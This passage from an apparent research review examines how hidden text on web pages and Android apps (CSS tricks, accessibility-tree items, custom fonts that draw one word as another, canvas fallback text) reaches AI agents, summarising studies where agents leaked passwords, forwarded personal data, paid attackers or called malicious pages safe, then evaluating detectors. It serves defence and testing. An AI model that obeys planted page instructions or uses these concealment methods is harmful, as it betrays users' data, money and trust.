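A second test imitated a malicious browser extension that adds a window to login pages, with text meant to make the agent send the user's login details elsewhere. One string was tuned on eight login pages and tried on eleven others. The agent gave away the username or password on six of the eleven, and both on three of those six.

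The researchers seem to have built the test prompts by inserting the string directly into the page's part of the prompt. If so, it reached the model every time, and the 83% measures only how often the model obeyed. They say an attacker could hide the string with transparent type, with CSS or in a link's address, but they tested none of these. Hiding it with display:none would normally fail, because the browser would leave the text out of the tree. The same strings did not work on two other small models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The test shows a serious weakness in one model whose workings the attacker could inspect, and it gives little idea of the rate for larger, closed models.

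*Not an A11y* (2026), by Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, did test concealment, using Android agents. The researchers built an app that showed harmless text on the screen and had one more item that appeared only in Android's accessibility tree. That item was an instruction to look up the phone's build number in the settings and report it. They then asked the agent to open the app and summarise its content.

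They used two agent programs, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, which both rely mainly on the accessibility tree. MobileRun can work with or without screenshots, and Mobile-Use always had them. With five trials for each configuration, the published rates come to these counts:

| Program and model | Completed the planted task, tree only | Completed the planted task, tree and screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| MobileRun, Gemma 4 31B | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
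| MobileRun, Qwen3.6 35B | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Mobile-Use, Gemma 4 31B | – | 4 of 5 |
| Mobile-Use, Qwen3.6 35B | – | 2 of 5 |

Screenshots made almost no difference in MobileRun. The models followed the instruction even though it was missing from the screenshot, so they apparently did not treat its absence as a reason for distrust. Across all the attacks in the study, most of which used text that the phone's owner could read, screenshots lowered the attack success rate in some configurations (the largest drop was from 89% to 62%) and raised it slightly in another.

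Hiding the text did not weaken the attack. In MobileRun, the attack succeeded in 95% of trials with Gemma and 65% with Qwen when it used the hidden item, compared with 95% and 60% when it used an instruction in a web page's terms and conditions. The wording differed, so the comparison is rough.

Counting only completed attacks understates how often the planted text reaches the model. Mobile-Use with Qwen finished the planted task in two of five trials but started it in four, for example by heading for the phone's settings, so the text must have reached the model in at least those four.

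Five trials is a small sample, and the researchers warn that leftovers from one trial, such as a settings page left open, may have affected the next. Android apps supply their own accessibility information, without HTML or aria attributes. But a phone's browser passes the accessible names on a web page to the same Android accessibility system, so an aria-label on the lamp page could reach these agents by a similar route.

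### Fonts that draw one letter as another

Computers store text as numeric codes, one for each character. A font file contains drawings of the characters, called glyphs, and a table that matches each code to a glyph. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), a study of language models that review scientific papers, explains how changing this table can make a stored instruction appear as harmless text. Web pages can load their own fonts, so a page's author can choose this table too.

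Suppose the lamp shop writes "The code word is teapot" in ordinary black type, with a custom font for the last word only. The font draws t as w, e as i, a as n and p as d, and leaves o unchanged, so sighted shoppers read "The code word is window". The DOM, the rendered text and the accessibility tree still contain "teapot", because the browser uses the font only to draw the letters. A screen reader would also say "teapot".

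A font draws a given character code the same way each time, so the two words have to correspond letter for letter. "Teapot" and "window" work because both have six letters and each begins and ends with the same letter. For longer passages, an attacker would need several fonts or a fair amount of meaningless text.

This version of the page is more useful to testers than the other ten because either answer is informative. "Teapot" means the agent read the page's code, and "window" means it read the picture. A hybrid agent's answer shows which of the two it relied on.

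#### Instructions in the codes

An attacker can use the mismatch in either direction. In *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) put the instruction in the character codes, where text-reading systems would find it, and showed people something harmless. They used web pages and PDF files to try to make six models from OpenAI and Anthropic pass on a company's slogan or a political opinion.

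| Planted content | Success in web pages | Success in PDF files |
|---|---|---|
| Company slogan | 47% | 70% |
| Political opinion | 20% | 63% |

The researchers attribute the lower rates for web pages to interference from HTML markup. The programs that fetched the pages may also have dropped some of the text, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Repeating the instruction raised the success rate from 10% for a single copy to as much as 50% for many. GPT-4.1 was the most susceptible of the six models, all of which are now old, at 77% for slogans and 80% for opinions.

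They also connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a Gmail account, with permission to send email, and gave it documents that used a custom font to hide requests to forward details from the chat. With a bluntly worded request, Claude sent the user's name in 50% of trials and never sent a social security or credit card number. If the user had earlier made a genuine request to send an email, the rate for names rose to 75%. With an innocent-sounding pretext, Claude sent the name in about 92% of trials, social security numbers in 20%, and credit card numbers in 30%.

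Text like this passes every check on colour, size, opacity, position and overlap because the letters on the screen are visible. Sixty antivirus programs also found nothing wrong with the fonts, which contain no malicious code.

#### Instructions on the screen

In December 2025, LayerX, a browser-security company, used the mismatch in reverse. Visitors to its test page saw a message about a video game, with steps to follow on their own computer that would have given an attacker control of it. In the page's code, the message was a run of meaningless characters, which a custom font displayed as readable English. The code also contained a long piece of fan fiction about the game, which visitors couldn't see because it was one pixel high and the same colour as the background.

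LayerX then asked 11 assistants whether the page was safe: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Dia, Fellou, Gemini, Genspark, Grok, Leo, Perplexity and Sigma. None detected the threat. They told the user the page was not a security concern, and many encouraged the user to follow the steps.

This is a different kind of attack from the others on the lamp page. The assistant receives no instruction, and the victim is the person who trusts its verdict. LayerX reported the problem to seven companies, with these results:

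| Company | Reply |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | Accepted the report on 17 December and opened a case |
| Google | Accepted it as high priority, then closed it on 27 January 2026 because the attack relied too much on social engineering |
| Anthropic | Out of scope, as social engineering and as a problem with the content of answers |
| OpenAI | Out of scope, for lack of the required impact |
| The maker of Dia | Out of scope, because the assistant did not send off user data or act without permission |
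| Perplexity | A known limitation of language models, and the user has to run the commands |
| xAI | Out of scope, as a problem with the model |

LayerX says that only Microsoft fully addressed the issue, but doesn't say what Microsoft changed. The companies are right that the attack depends on a person carrying out the steps, but that person was careful enough to ask the assistant first whether they were safe. An assistant that has read only the code hasn't checked how the page looks, and LayerX reasonably recommends that it avoid calling the page safe.

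LayerX also claims that a custom font can compromise "every AI system in the market", which goes beyond its test. It describes the 11 assistants it tested as non-agentic, meaning that they fetched the HTML without fully rendering the page. A screenshot-based agent would receive the same message as the visitor. LayerX did not test whether such an agent would warn the user or follow the steps itself.

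Malwarebytes' *Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide malicious commands* (2026) advises people to paste the exact command into an assistant and ask about it. With a custom font, this works only if the user types the command out. Copying it from the page copies the underlying character codes, so the assistant would receive meaningless characters. The user could detect the trick by noticing that the pasted text looks nothing like the text on the page.

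### Words made of pixels

The photograph of the lamp is the simplest case for a screenshot-based agent, because the words on the box are in the screenshot and the model can read them if they are large enough. The DOM contains only an image element with the file's address and perhaps an alt text such as "Brass desk lamp", so a DOM-based or accessibility-tree agent learns that there is a picture of a lamp but doesn't receive the code word.

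If the shop wrote no alt text, the agent gets even less information. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) prints the accessibility tree of a forum page, where one line is only the word "image" and an empty name. The tree also gives the destination of every link, which a screenshot does not show. *WebCanvas* (2024), a benchmark for web agents, adds screenshots partly because the tree can miss important information on the page.

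Alt text can give text-reading agents the words in an image. If a shop describes the photograph as "Brass desk lamp beside its box, which reads: The code word is teapot", both kinds of text-reading agent could receive the sentence. Some sites generate alt text automatically with image recognition. If the software transcribes words in pictures, an attacker could reach these agents by uploading a photograph, without writing any alt text.

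Whether an agent can read the letters in a screenshot also depends on the size at which the page displays the photograph. If the file is 2,000 pixels wide and the page shows it at 500, letters 20 pixels high in the file are 5 pixels high in the screenshot, about the smallest that recent models read well. An agent that opens the file itself gets the letters at full size, so it may read small print that a shopper could read only by enlarging the photograph.

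Some maps, games and document editors draw their text on a canvas. If the lamp shop did this with its product description, the words would look like ordinary text to shoppers and screenshot-based agents, but the DOM would contain only a canvas element in their place. The description might still appear in the script that draws it, so an agent that receives the raw HTML with its scripts could find it there.

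The canvas element can also contain substitute text for its drawing. Browsers don't paint this text, but they normally include it in the accessibility tree for visitors who can't see the drawing. A canvas can therefore show shoppers one description and give accessibility-tree agents another, much as a custom font can. The drawing and the substitute text are independent, so they don't have to match letter for letter.

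Words in an SVG, a format for drawings made of lines and shapes, are in the DOM if the drawing is part of the page and stores them as text. If the designer has converted the letters to outlines, or the page loads the drawing as a separate image file, the words appear only in the screenshot.

Some attacks on screenshot-based agents steer the model by slightly changing an image's pixels. These changes contain no words that a person or machine could transcribe, so they are not hidden text.

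## How often agents obey hidden text that reaches them

Even when a planted instruction reaches a model, the model may ignore it, warn the user, or try to follow it and fail. Published attack success rates range from 0% to 100%, mostly because the studies used different tasks, models and wordings. Some of the rates also include trials in which the text never reached the model.

### Instructions taken from real pages

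The 15,387 instructions that Khodayari and colleagues collected from the web are the most realistic test material, since site owners and others wrote them for actual AI systems. The researchers picked 100 distinct instructions at random, took one page for each, and had 13 models summarise every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The formats were plain text, with the tags stripped out; HTML, with its tags, scripts and comments; the raw response, which added the HTTP headers; and a Playwright snapshot, which outlines the rendered page. The researchers checked every answer by hand.

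Some formats cannot contain certain instructions. The counts in this table come from the study, and the other columns follow from what each format keeps.

| Where the instruction was | Number | Plain text | HTML | Raw response | Snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Ordinary page elements | 4,608 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the accessibility tree omits them |
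| Structured data for search engines | 1,996 | Depends on the program | Usually | Yes | No |
| Code comments | 675 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Metadata and page titles | 221 | Titles at most | Yes | Yes | Titles at most |

Instructions in page elements were usually hidden by low contrast, overlapping elements, positions outside the viewport or tiny type. Less common methods were boxes no more than a pixel wide or high (851 cases), clipping (108), placing the text behind another layer (29) and moving it far off-screen (20).

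The study counted text as hidden if its contrast ratio was below 4.5:1. This includes mid-grey (#777777) on white, at 4.48:1, so visitors could probably read some of the 2,397 low-contrast instructions. The 100 test instructions came from the same collection, so the results cover planted instructions in general, including some that people can see.

| Page format | Model obeyed | Run ended in an error | Model obeyed, leaving out errors |
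|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.2–0.3% |

Khodayari and colleagues attribute the differences to markup, which shows a model that a sentence is in a comment or an invisible element. The formats also differed in how often the input was too long for the model and in whether the input contained the instruction at all.

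Long inputs explain little of the gap. HTML pages and raw responses often exceeded what a model could read, and these failed runs count as ones in which the model didn't obey. Leaving them out, as in the last column, raises the rate for HTML only to 1.4%, about a third of the rate for plain text. The errors matter somewhat more for the smallest models, which obeyed in 24 of their 300 plain-text runs (8%) and, judging by the published rates, in about 26 of their other 900. Even if all 195 of their errors fell in those 900 runs, leaving them out would raise the rate there only to 3.7%.

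Missing text would have lowered the rates for the other formats, yet the models obeyed least often when given the raw response, the only format that contains every instruction. If headers were as common in the sample as in the whole collection, about half of the plain-text runs contained no instruction, and the models obeyed in about 8% of the rest. The share without an instruction may be smaller, because the researchers sampled distinct instructions and many headers repeat the same few.

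Snapshots leave out text under display:none, which plain text keeps, so missing text could account for part of their low rate. But the researchers found only 281 instructions hidden with display:none or visibility:hidden, probably too few to explain a fall from 3.9% to 1.1%.

The markup explanation is therefore the best supported, though the experiment doesn't isolate it. An HTML page is also much longer than its text, and a model may miss one odd sentence because the file is long, regardless of where the sentence appears. A cleaner test would put the instruction in inputs of the same length and change only the tags around it.

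### How much the model matters

The researchers also recorded how often a model pointed out the planted instruction in its answer. This gives a rough check on whether the instruction reached the model, because a model that points it out must have received it.

| Models | Runs | Obeyed | Pointed out the instruction | Highest possible obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, up to 8 billion parameters | 1,200 | 4.2% | 4.8% | About half |
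| Medium | 2,000 | 0.6% | 20.7% | About 3% |
| Large, 70 billion or more | 1,200 | 1.2% | 13.8% | About 8% |
| Closed (GPT-5.4 and Seed 2.0 Mini) | 800 | 0.6% | 25.1% | About 2.5% |

The last column assumes that the instruction reached the model only in runs where the model obeyed it or pointed it out. This surely overstates how often models obey instructions that reach them, since they also ignore some without comment, so the real figure for each class is between the "Obeyed" column and the last one. That range is narrow and low for the closed and medium models. For the small models, it is too wide to show whether they resisted the instructions or mostly didn't receive them.

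Small models also account for roughly 26 of the 30 cases in which agents obeyed hidden instructions in formats other than plain text. The study's best estimate of the risk from such instructions is close to zero for capable models reading HTML or snapshots.

A model can point out a planted instruction and still follow it. This happened in six runs, for example when the model switched to German or returned the requested output with a warning.

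The instructions in the collection are crude. About 99% tell the model to drop its current task, and 43% add language meant to switch off its restrictions. The most common template asks for random numbers, which is out of place in a page the model is summarising. The rates above are for this kind of text, and agents obey better-disguised text much more often.

### Whether the place in the code matters

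In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) put the same messages in different parts of a page, so their study is a useful check on the markup explanation. They tested models as phishing detectors, which examine a page and decide whether it is a fake login page. A phishing detector isn't a web agent because it doesn't click or type, but in this study it received the page's HTML, a screenshot and the address, which is much the same input as a hybrid agent gets.

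The researchers built fake login pages for ten well-known brands and planted each of 25 messages in each of eight places, making 2,000 pages. Without a planted message, every model recognised every page as phishing. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model gave any answer other than "phishing", including a refusal or output in the wrong format.

| Model | Short instructions | Detailed instructions | With safeguards |
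|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% |

The columns differ in what the detector's developer told the model. The detailed instructions explain how to inspect a page for phishing. The safeguards mark everything from the page as untrusted, list each brand's real domains, and check the format of the answer. GPT-5's rate ranges from 39.9% to 0.3% across the columns, so the program around the model can matter as much as the model. With weaker models, though, the safeguards increase false alarms. Gemma 3 wrongly called 25.2% of ordinary small websites phishing with the safeguards, up from 6.5%.

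Messages in metadata, comments and invisible elements generally succeeded more often than faint text on the page or text inside images. The faint text was also in the HTML, and a model might have read it in the screenshot too, so it was at least as likely to reach the model as the hidden messages. This is some evidence against the view that models are less likely to obey text in a suspicious part of the code.

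The wording of the messages may explain the conflict. The most successful ones made a claim about the page, such as that a university had built it for security training, rather than giving the model an order. With short instructions, they succeeded in 58.3% of GPT-5's trials and 97.3% of Grok 4 Fast's. Metadata normally describes a page, so a false description there may not look odd, whereas an order to stop the current task and print random numbers looks odd anywhere. Accepting a false claim is also a different mistake from following a stranger's orders, so a rule against following instructions in web pages doesn't cover it.

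Koide and colleagues also tested models on two simpler screenshot tasks, deciding whether a page asks for login details and naming its brand. They planted text in nearly the background colour on 40 pages. GPT-5 got 20% of the pages wrong in the first task and 12.5% in the second, Llama 4 Maverick 25% and 2.5%, Grok 4 Fast 7.5% and 5%, and Gemma 3 2.5% in both. These rates depend on both whether the model read the text and whether it obeyed, so Gemma may have failed to read the faint text. The researchers suspect that weaker models generally fail to read it, which would mean that models better at reading faint text are easier to attack through a screenshot.

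A message in the page's address alone was less effective, but still misled GPT-5 on 20% of 200 pages, Llama 4 Maverick on 22% and Grok 4 Fast on 33.5%. Gemma 3 made no mistakes. Many agent programs give the model the current address along with the observation, so planted text in an address can also reach a screenshot-based agent.

The models did no better on real phishing sites. The researchers added messages to 25 of these sites, and with short instructions the attacks succeeded between 52% and 78% of the time.

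### When the planted text fits the task

About eight pages in a million contain planted instructions. At the obedience rates of 1.1% to 3.9% measured for HTML and plain text, an agent reading random pages would obey such instructions about once every 3 to 11 million pages. But attackers can bring agents to their pages and write text that suits the agents' tasks.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a site that posed as the documentation of a Python library. Its operators had pushed it up the search results for people and agents with installation problems. Text positioned far off the left side of the screen presented a three-dollar licence key as the fix for an error. To a coding agent trying to fix the error, buying the key looks like part of the job.

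The security company Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments with no spending limit, and ran it on the site in a sandbox with 26 models. The agent paid when it ran on four of them: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Zscaler's four out of 26 is a share of models, so it can't be compared with the share of trials in other studies. Zscaler doesn't report how many trials it ran per model, and a model that paid once might refuse nine times in ten. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of the off-screen text, because the site repeated similar instructions in its structured data and showed payment options openly to human visitors. An agent that never received the off-screen text might have paid too.

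In a second test, the site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and its hidden text claimed to be from the official site. When the researchers included the real DeBank site among the pages, no model was fooled. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when given it alongside other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given it alone. As with the list of real domains in the phishing study, the models were much less likely to be fooled when they had trustworthy information to compare against.

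In *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured how the user's task affects whether an agent obeys planted instructions. They gave an agent an inbox with a planted email asking it to do something harmful, such as sending the user's private files to someone. Gemini 2.5 Pro started on the harmful task in 96.7% of runs when the user had asked for replies to the emails, and in 16.7% when the user had asked for a summary. Writing replies already involves reading requests and acting on them, so the planted request doesn't stand out.

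Every run in the web study was a summarization task, so an agent that answers messages, fills in forms or fixes software is likely to obey hidden text more often than the study's low figures suggest.

### Do screenshot-based agents obey less?

VPI-Bench also seems to show a large difference between designs. Its 306 test cases use working copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messenger and an email program. The planted text is visible in a pop-up, message or email and is also in the page's HTML. It can therefore reach either design, so the results mainly measure how often agents obey it.

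The screenshot-based agents ran on Anthropic's computer-use system, which can also use local files and run commands. The hybrid agents ran on Browser Use. The highest success rate was 51% among the screenshot-based agents and 100% among the hybrids. Most of the models are now old, but one of them, Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran in both systems, which allows a closer comparison:

| Site | Sonnet 3.7, screenshot-based | Sonnet 3.7, hybrid |
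|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 31.7% | 100% |
| Booking.com | 36.7% | 98.3% |
| BBC News | 16.7% | 96.5% |
| Messenger | 46.2% | 16.7% |
| Email | 37.2% | 36.7% |

Screenshots do not seem to make a model more careful in general. The screenshot-based agent did far better against the pop-ups on the first three sites, no better against emails, and worse against messages, although the messenger results come from only 13 test cases for one design and 10 for the other.

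Cao and colleagues attribute the gap to Anthropic's protections. The company trains its models to resist such instructions and adds a separate layer of defence to its computer-use system, but the Browser Use agents lacked that layer. This explanation fits the results if the layer catches pop-ups better than messages. The screenshot-based agent also had to upload local files or run commands, while the hybrid had to copy data from a Google Drive account, and these harmful tasks may differ in difficulty and apparent danger.

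Two more comparisons suggest that the form of input an agent receives isn't decisive. With the same screenshots and system, the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 carried out the harmful task on the Amazon copy in 4.4% of runs, against 31.7% for Sonnet 3.7. On Booking.com, Sonnet 3.5 recognised the attack in 64.4% of runs, and Sonnet 3.7 in 16.7%. DeepSeek-V3 doesn't accept images, so it must have worked from Browser Use's text alone. Its rates of 75% to 83% on the three pop-up sites are close to those of most models that could also receive screenshots.

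A low attack success rate can also make a weak agent look safer than it is. Cao and colleagues tested UI-TARS, a small model trained to operate screens, on some of the same cases. It attempted the harmful task in 79% of the Amazon cases and 70% of the messenger cases, but never completed it because it clicked in the wrong places and announced steps it didn't take. A more capable model with the same judgement would have completed the task. Comparisons of agents should therefore include attempts as well as successes.

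Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) removed most of these confounds in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*. They ran the same model, Qwen3-VL-8B, 540 times in each design, with the same pop-ups on copies of the same ten websites and without a vendor's extra protection.

| Result without any defence | Hybrid | Screenshot-based |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reached the attacker's page | 100% | 93.3% |
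| Agent clicked or typed there | 84.7% | 93.3% |
| Agent completed the harmful step | 89.3% | 92.0% |

The last row can exceed the one above it because a third of the pop-ups started a download directly and had no further page to visit. The gap between the designs almost disappears, and it remained small when the researchers added defences and adapted the pop-ups to each defence. On average, the agents then completed the harmful step in 92% of runs in both designs. Of two other models tested on the adapted pages, Gemma 4 12B completed the harmful step more often as a screenshot-based agent (92.2% against 84.1%), while Muse Glimmer 30B did so more often as a hybrid (94.7% against 83.9%).

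This is good evidence that screenshots give no general protection, but it has two limits. The hybrid agent received the pop-up's text only through its screenshot, so both designs read the text in the same way, and the experiment doesn't show whether a model gives a sentence more weight when it comes from an element list. The models also have 8 to 30 billion parameters, so the rates for the strongest current models may well be lower.

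Warning the model did not help in either benchmark. Cao and colleagues told the agents to beware of planted instructions, and attack success rates rose for some combinations of model and site and fell for others. Zhang and colleagues tested three such warnings, which left the rate at 89% to 94% for the hybrid agent and raised it to between 97% and 99% for the screenshot-based one. The phishing study's detailed instructions helped GPT-5 a great deal but made Grok 4 Fast worse. A warning seems to help only if the model is good enough to apply it, and developers have to test that for each model.

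### A button with a hidden destination

In these last experiments, the attacker hides only where a pop-up's button leads, which is found only in the page's HTML. The pop-ups contain no instructions that need hiding. One is a notice that the session has expired, with a sign-in button, and others are requests for a security check or offers of price alerts.

For the lamp shop, this would be a pop-up saying that the customer must sign in again before ordering. A screenshot shows the words and the button, but the button links to a stranger's server, which shows a login form or starts a download. An agent trying to finish the order clicks the button and, if a form appears, enters a name and password. In the download version, the hybrid agent requested the file in all 180 runs.

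Neither design received the link's address before the click, because the screenshot couldn't show it and the hybrid agent's element list gave only each element's number, role and label. An agent can therefore go wrong when its observation omits text as well as when it includes planted text. An accessibility-tree snapshot that prints link destinations would have included the address, as would the raw HTML, but the model would still have had to notice that the address didn't belong to the shop.

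Many people would click the same button, and the study has no human comparison group. But a person who rests the mouse on a link can usually see where it goes, and a password manager normally won't fill in a password on an unfamiliar site. An agent program can give its model similar help, whether the agent uses screenshots or the DOM, because the program controls the browser and can look up the address before it carries out a click.

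## Detecting hidden text by comparing page code with the rendered page

Sun and colleagues suggest that agents compare the DOM with the screenshot in a separate step. The agent program already has the page's code, the browser's measurements and the screenshot, so it can compare them without a language model, before the agent's own model reads anything. The comparison shows whether people can see a piece of text, but not whether the text tries to steer the agent, which is all that most published detectors look for.

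### The checks, step by step

The program starts with all text in the DOM, plus the names and descriptions that the browser gives to screen readers. It then works through six steps. The limits below are examples that a developer would have to tune on real pages.

1. Style: mark the text as hidden if it has no layout box or if its computed visibility isn't "visible". Multiply the opacity of its element by that of every element around it, and mark the text as hidden if the result is below 0.1.
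2. Size: mark it as hidden if its letters are less than 6 pixels high, or if its container cuts it down to a box a few pixels wide or high.
3. Position: mark it as hidden if it lies beyond the top or left edge, where scrolling doesn't go.
4. Contrast: mark it as hidden if its contrast ratio with the colour behind it is below 1.5:1.
5. Cover: look up what is in front at several points along the text, and mark the text as hidden if something opaque covers it.
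6. Pixels: read the words in a full-page screenshot with OCR and match them against the remaining text. Mark text without a match as hidden, and list any words that are only in the picture.

Names and descriptions stored in attributes have no style, size or position, so they go straight to step 6. The table shows what happens to the lamp shop's ten sentences and the version with a custom font.

| Where the sentence is | Result |
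|---|---|
| display:none | Hidden (step 1) |
| visibility:hidden | Hidden (step 1) |
| opacity:0 | Hidden (step 1) |
| 4-pixel type | Hidden (step 2) |
| Far off-screen | Hidden (step 3) |
| #F5F5F5 on white | Hidden (step 4), at 1.09:1 |
| Under the cookie notice | Hidden (step 5) until the notice closes |
| Only in the aria-label | Hidden (step 6), with no match in the picture |
| Only in the photograph | In the picture only (step 6) |
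| Custom font | Mismatch (step 6): "teapot" in the code, "window" in the picture |
| Below the first screen | Passes, since visitors can scroll to it |

Step 6 alone would catch most of these sentences, but faint text requires the other steps. If the OCR program can read the grey sentence, the sentence matches the page code and passes as visible, even though shoppers overlook it. The comparison works best with OCR that reads about as well as a person, because better OCR passes text that people miss.

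The OCR program will also misread some ordinary text. If it gets 98% of characters right, with independent errors, it reproduces all 23 characters of "The code word is teapot" only 63% of the time. A program that required exact matches would mark more than a third of such visible sentences as hidden. Allowing two wrong characters lets about 99% of them pass. But allowing errors in a quarter of the characters would make the program miss the custom font, because "teapot" and "window" differ in five places, about a fifth of the sentence.

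Step 4 has trouble with text over a photograph, which has no single background colour, so the program has to sample pixels around the letters. The contrast limit is also a compromise, because setting it at the accessibility minimum of 4.5:1 would remove many readable grey captions. The faint text in the phone study had a much lower ratio, about 1.1:1.

### Withhold hidden text or label it

Once the program has sorted the text, it can withhold the hidden text or pass on everything with the hidden parts labelled. *The Cognitive Firewall* (Lan and Kaul, 2026), a defence for browser agents, follows the first option as a rule, under which the agent must not reason over information that its user can't perceive.

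If T is again the text that reaches a model through the page's code and I the text that reaches it through the image, a text-reading agent with this filter receives at most the overlap, T ∩ I. A hybrid agent gains less, because it still receives the whole picture:

exposure of a filtered hybrid agent = (T ∩ I) ∪ I = I

With the filter, the agent is exposed to the same hidden text as a screenshot-based agent. It would still receive the words in the photograph, and probably the grey sentence, unless the program also painted over the suspicious areas before sending the screenshot.

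Labelling keeps all the information. The program might pass on the basket button's name with a note that it doesn't appear on the screen, and the model would decide what to do with it. This assumes that a model that recognises suspicious text will also ignore it. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on pages with planted instructions. They asked fifteen models to classify each page and, in a separate run, to carry out a user's task on it. In 74% of the cases where a model followed the planted instruction, the same model had flagged it as an attack.

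Recognizing an attack may not stop a model from following it, as the results for two of the models show. The published accuracy and false-alarm rates imply that Claude Sonnet 5 flagged about 98% of the attacked pages and GPT-5.5 about 97%. Yet Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the instruction on 19.7% of pages, and GPT-5.5 on 2.0%. The models didn't see their own verdicts while they worked, so this isn't a direct test of labels, but it suggests that developers shouldn't leave the decision to the model alone.

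### Hidden text that belongs on the page

Withholding hidden text also removes text that the page's author hid for good reasons:

| Hidden text | What the agent loses | How a developer could keep it |
|---|---|---|
| The name "Search" on a magnifying-glass button | What the button does | Pass on short names of clickable elements |
| The returns policy in a closed panel | The policy | Let the agent open the panel |
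| Alt text on a photograph | What the photograph shows | Have a model describe the photograph |
| Off-screen headings for screen readers | Some of the page's structure | Usually nothing is needed |

An attacker can exploit each exception to some extent. For example, "The code word is teapot" is short enough to pass as a button's name. Opening a panel is safer because the text then appears on the screen, where the agent's user can also see it. The rule also assumes that the user can see, but for a blind user, the hidden instructions for screen readers are part of the page.

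Reading the screenshot takes much longer than the other steps. Lan and Kaul measured about 0.06 milliseconds for their checks in the browser. *SnapGuard*, which detects planted instructions from screenshots, takes 1.81 seconds per image and spends 98.8% of that time preparing and reading the text with the OCR program Tesseract. Over a task of 20 steps, that adds 36 seconds. Replacing Tesseract with GPT-4o or Qwen3-VL raised the time to about 16 seconds per image but the overall score only from 0.75 to 0.76. In the same study, DeepSeek-OCR took 79 seconds to extract the text from an image.

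### A style check in the browser

Lan and Kaul's Cognitive Firewall has three stages. A program in the browser, called the Sentinel, looks for hidden text, a model in the cloud looks for manipulative wording, and a guard checks each action against a list of permitted sites and types of request. If the Sentinel finds hidden text, it refuses the whole page, so a single menu that is transparent until it fades in could stop the agent.

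The design lists opacity, font size and position, but the published algorithm checks only the opacity and font size of the element directly around each text. It then uses a small local model to judge whether the text is malicious. On the lamp page, which contains no instructions, the style checks would catch only the sentence with zero opacity, one of ten. They would miss that sentence too if the shop had set the opacity on an outer container. The prototype doesn't compute contrast or analyze pixels.

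The test set had 1,000 samples, of which 678 were attacks. Based on the published shares, 240 of these attacks hid text with CSS. The Sentinel stopped 89 attacks, or 13.1%. Even if all 89 came from the CSS group, it caught only 37% of that group. One likely reason is that the algorithm doesn't check whether text is behind another layer, as it was in some samples.

The complete system let through six attacks (0.88%), but detecting hidden text contributed little to this result. The cloud model stopped 323 attacks and the action guard stopped 259. The guard blocks forbidden requests regardless of what the model has read. It also caused the false alarms on ordinary tasks (1.7%), so that figure doesn't show how often the Sentinel would refuse pages with closed menus or screen-reader text.

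Lan and Kaul also split instructions into single letters, each in its own element. The Sentinel stopped none of these attacks, but the later stages stopped all of them. A program that follows the six steps should therefore join neighbouring letters into lines before it compares or evaluates them.

### Detectors that judge the words

Most other detectors judge text by what it asks for. Used alone, this test produces false alarms, since a web page about prompt injection may quote many instructions in plain view. *PhantomLint* (2025), a tool for documents, therefore first finds passages that read like instructions to a model, then compares the output of different programs, including OCR, to test whether those passages contain hidden text.

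*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors that read text with detectors that read images. The attacks included Liao and colleagues' nearly transparent form fields. The table gives the share of attacks that the best single detector of each type found.

| Planted content | Best text detector | Best image detector |
|---|---|---|
| Low-opacity fields with an explicit instruction | 100% | 78% |
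| Low-opacity fields without one | 0% | – |
| Pop-ups | 1% | 75% |
| Forum posts | 61% | 93% |
| Altered pixels without readable words | – | 6% |

No text detector flagged any of the 186 texts in the second row. These texts present a field as the right place for the user's data, as an ordinary label does, and don't give orders. A check of the field's opacity wouldn't depend on the wording, and could have flagged them if its limit was high enough.

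Judging the words is also fragile. When Liu and colleagues rewrote the forum posts to remove explicit instructions but keep the attacker's aim, the detection rate of PromptArmor, a detector that uses GPT-4o, fell from 70% to 36%. Combining several detectors finds more attacks but raises more false alarms. All the text detectors together wrongly flagged 2.48% of comments and issue reports. A page in that collection has 6.7 of these on average, so if the errors are independent, the share of clean pages with at least one false alarm is:

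1 − (1 − 0.0248)^6.7 ≈ 15.5%

*SnapGuard* uses the same benchmark. It measures how much brightness varies across an image, since screenshots with planted content tend to be smoother, and looks for phrases that request an action. It found 66% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of clean embedded images and 14% of clean screenshots. At the 14% rate, an agent that visits ten pages per task would get at least one false alarm in about 78% of tasks, if the errors are independent.

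To find faint text, SnapGuard reads each image twice, the second time after inverting every pixel with a brightness above 240. It still needs the original because inversion turns a white background black, which hides ordinary black text. For grey text at level 235 on white, the inversion changes the background but not the letters, raising the contrast ratio from 1.19:1 to 17.6:1. But the lamp page's #F5F5F5 text is at level 245, so its letters are inverted too and end up at level 10 on black, which lowers the ratio from 1.09:1 to 1.06:1. In the whole test, the second reading raised the detection rate from 57% to 66%.

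#### BrowseSafe

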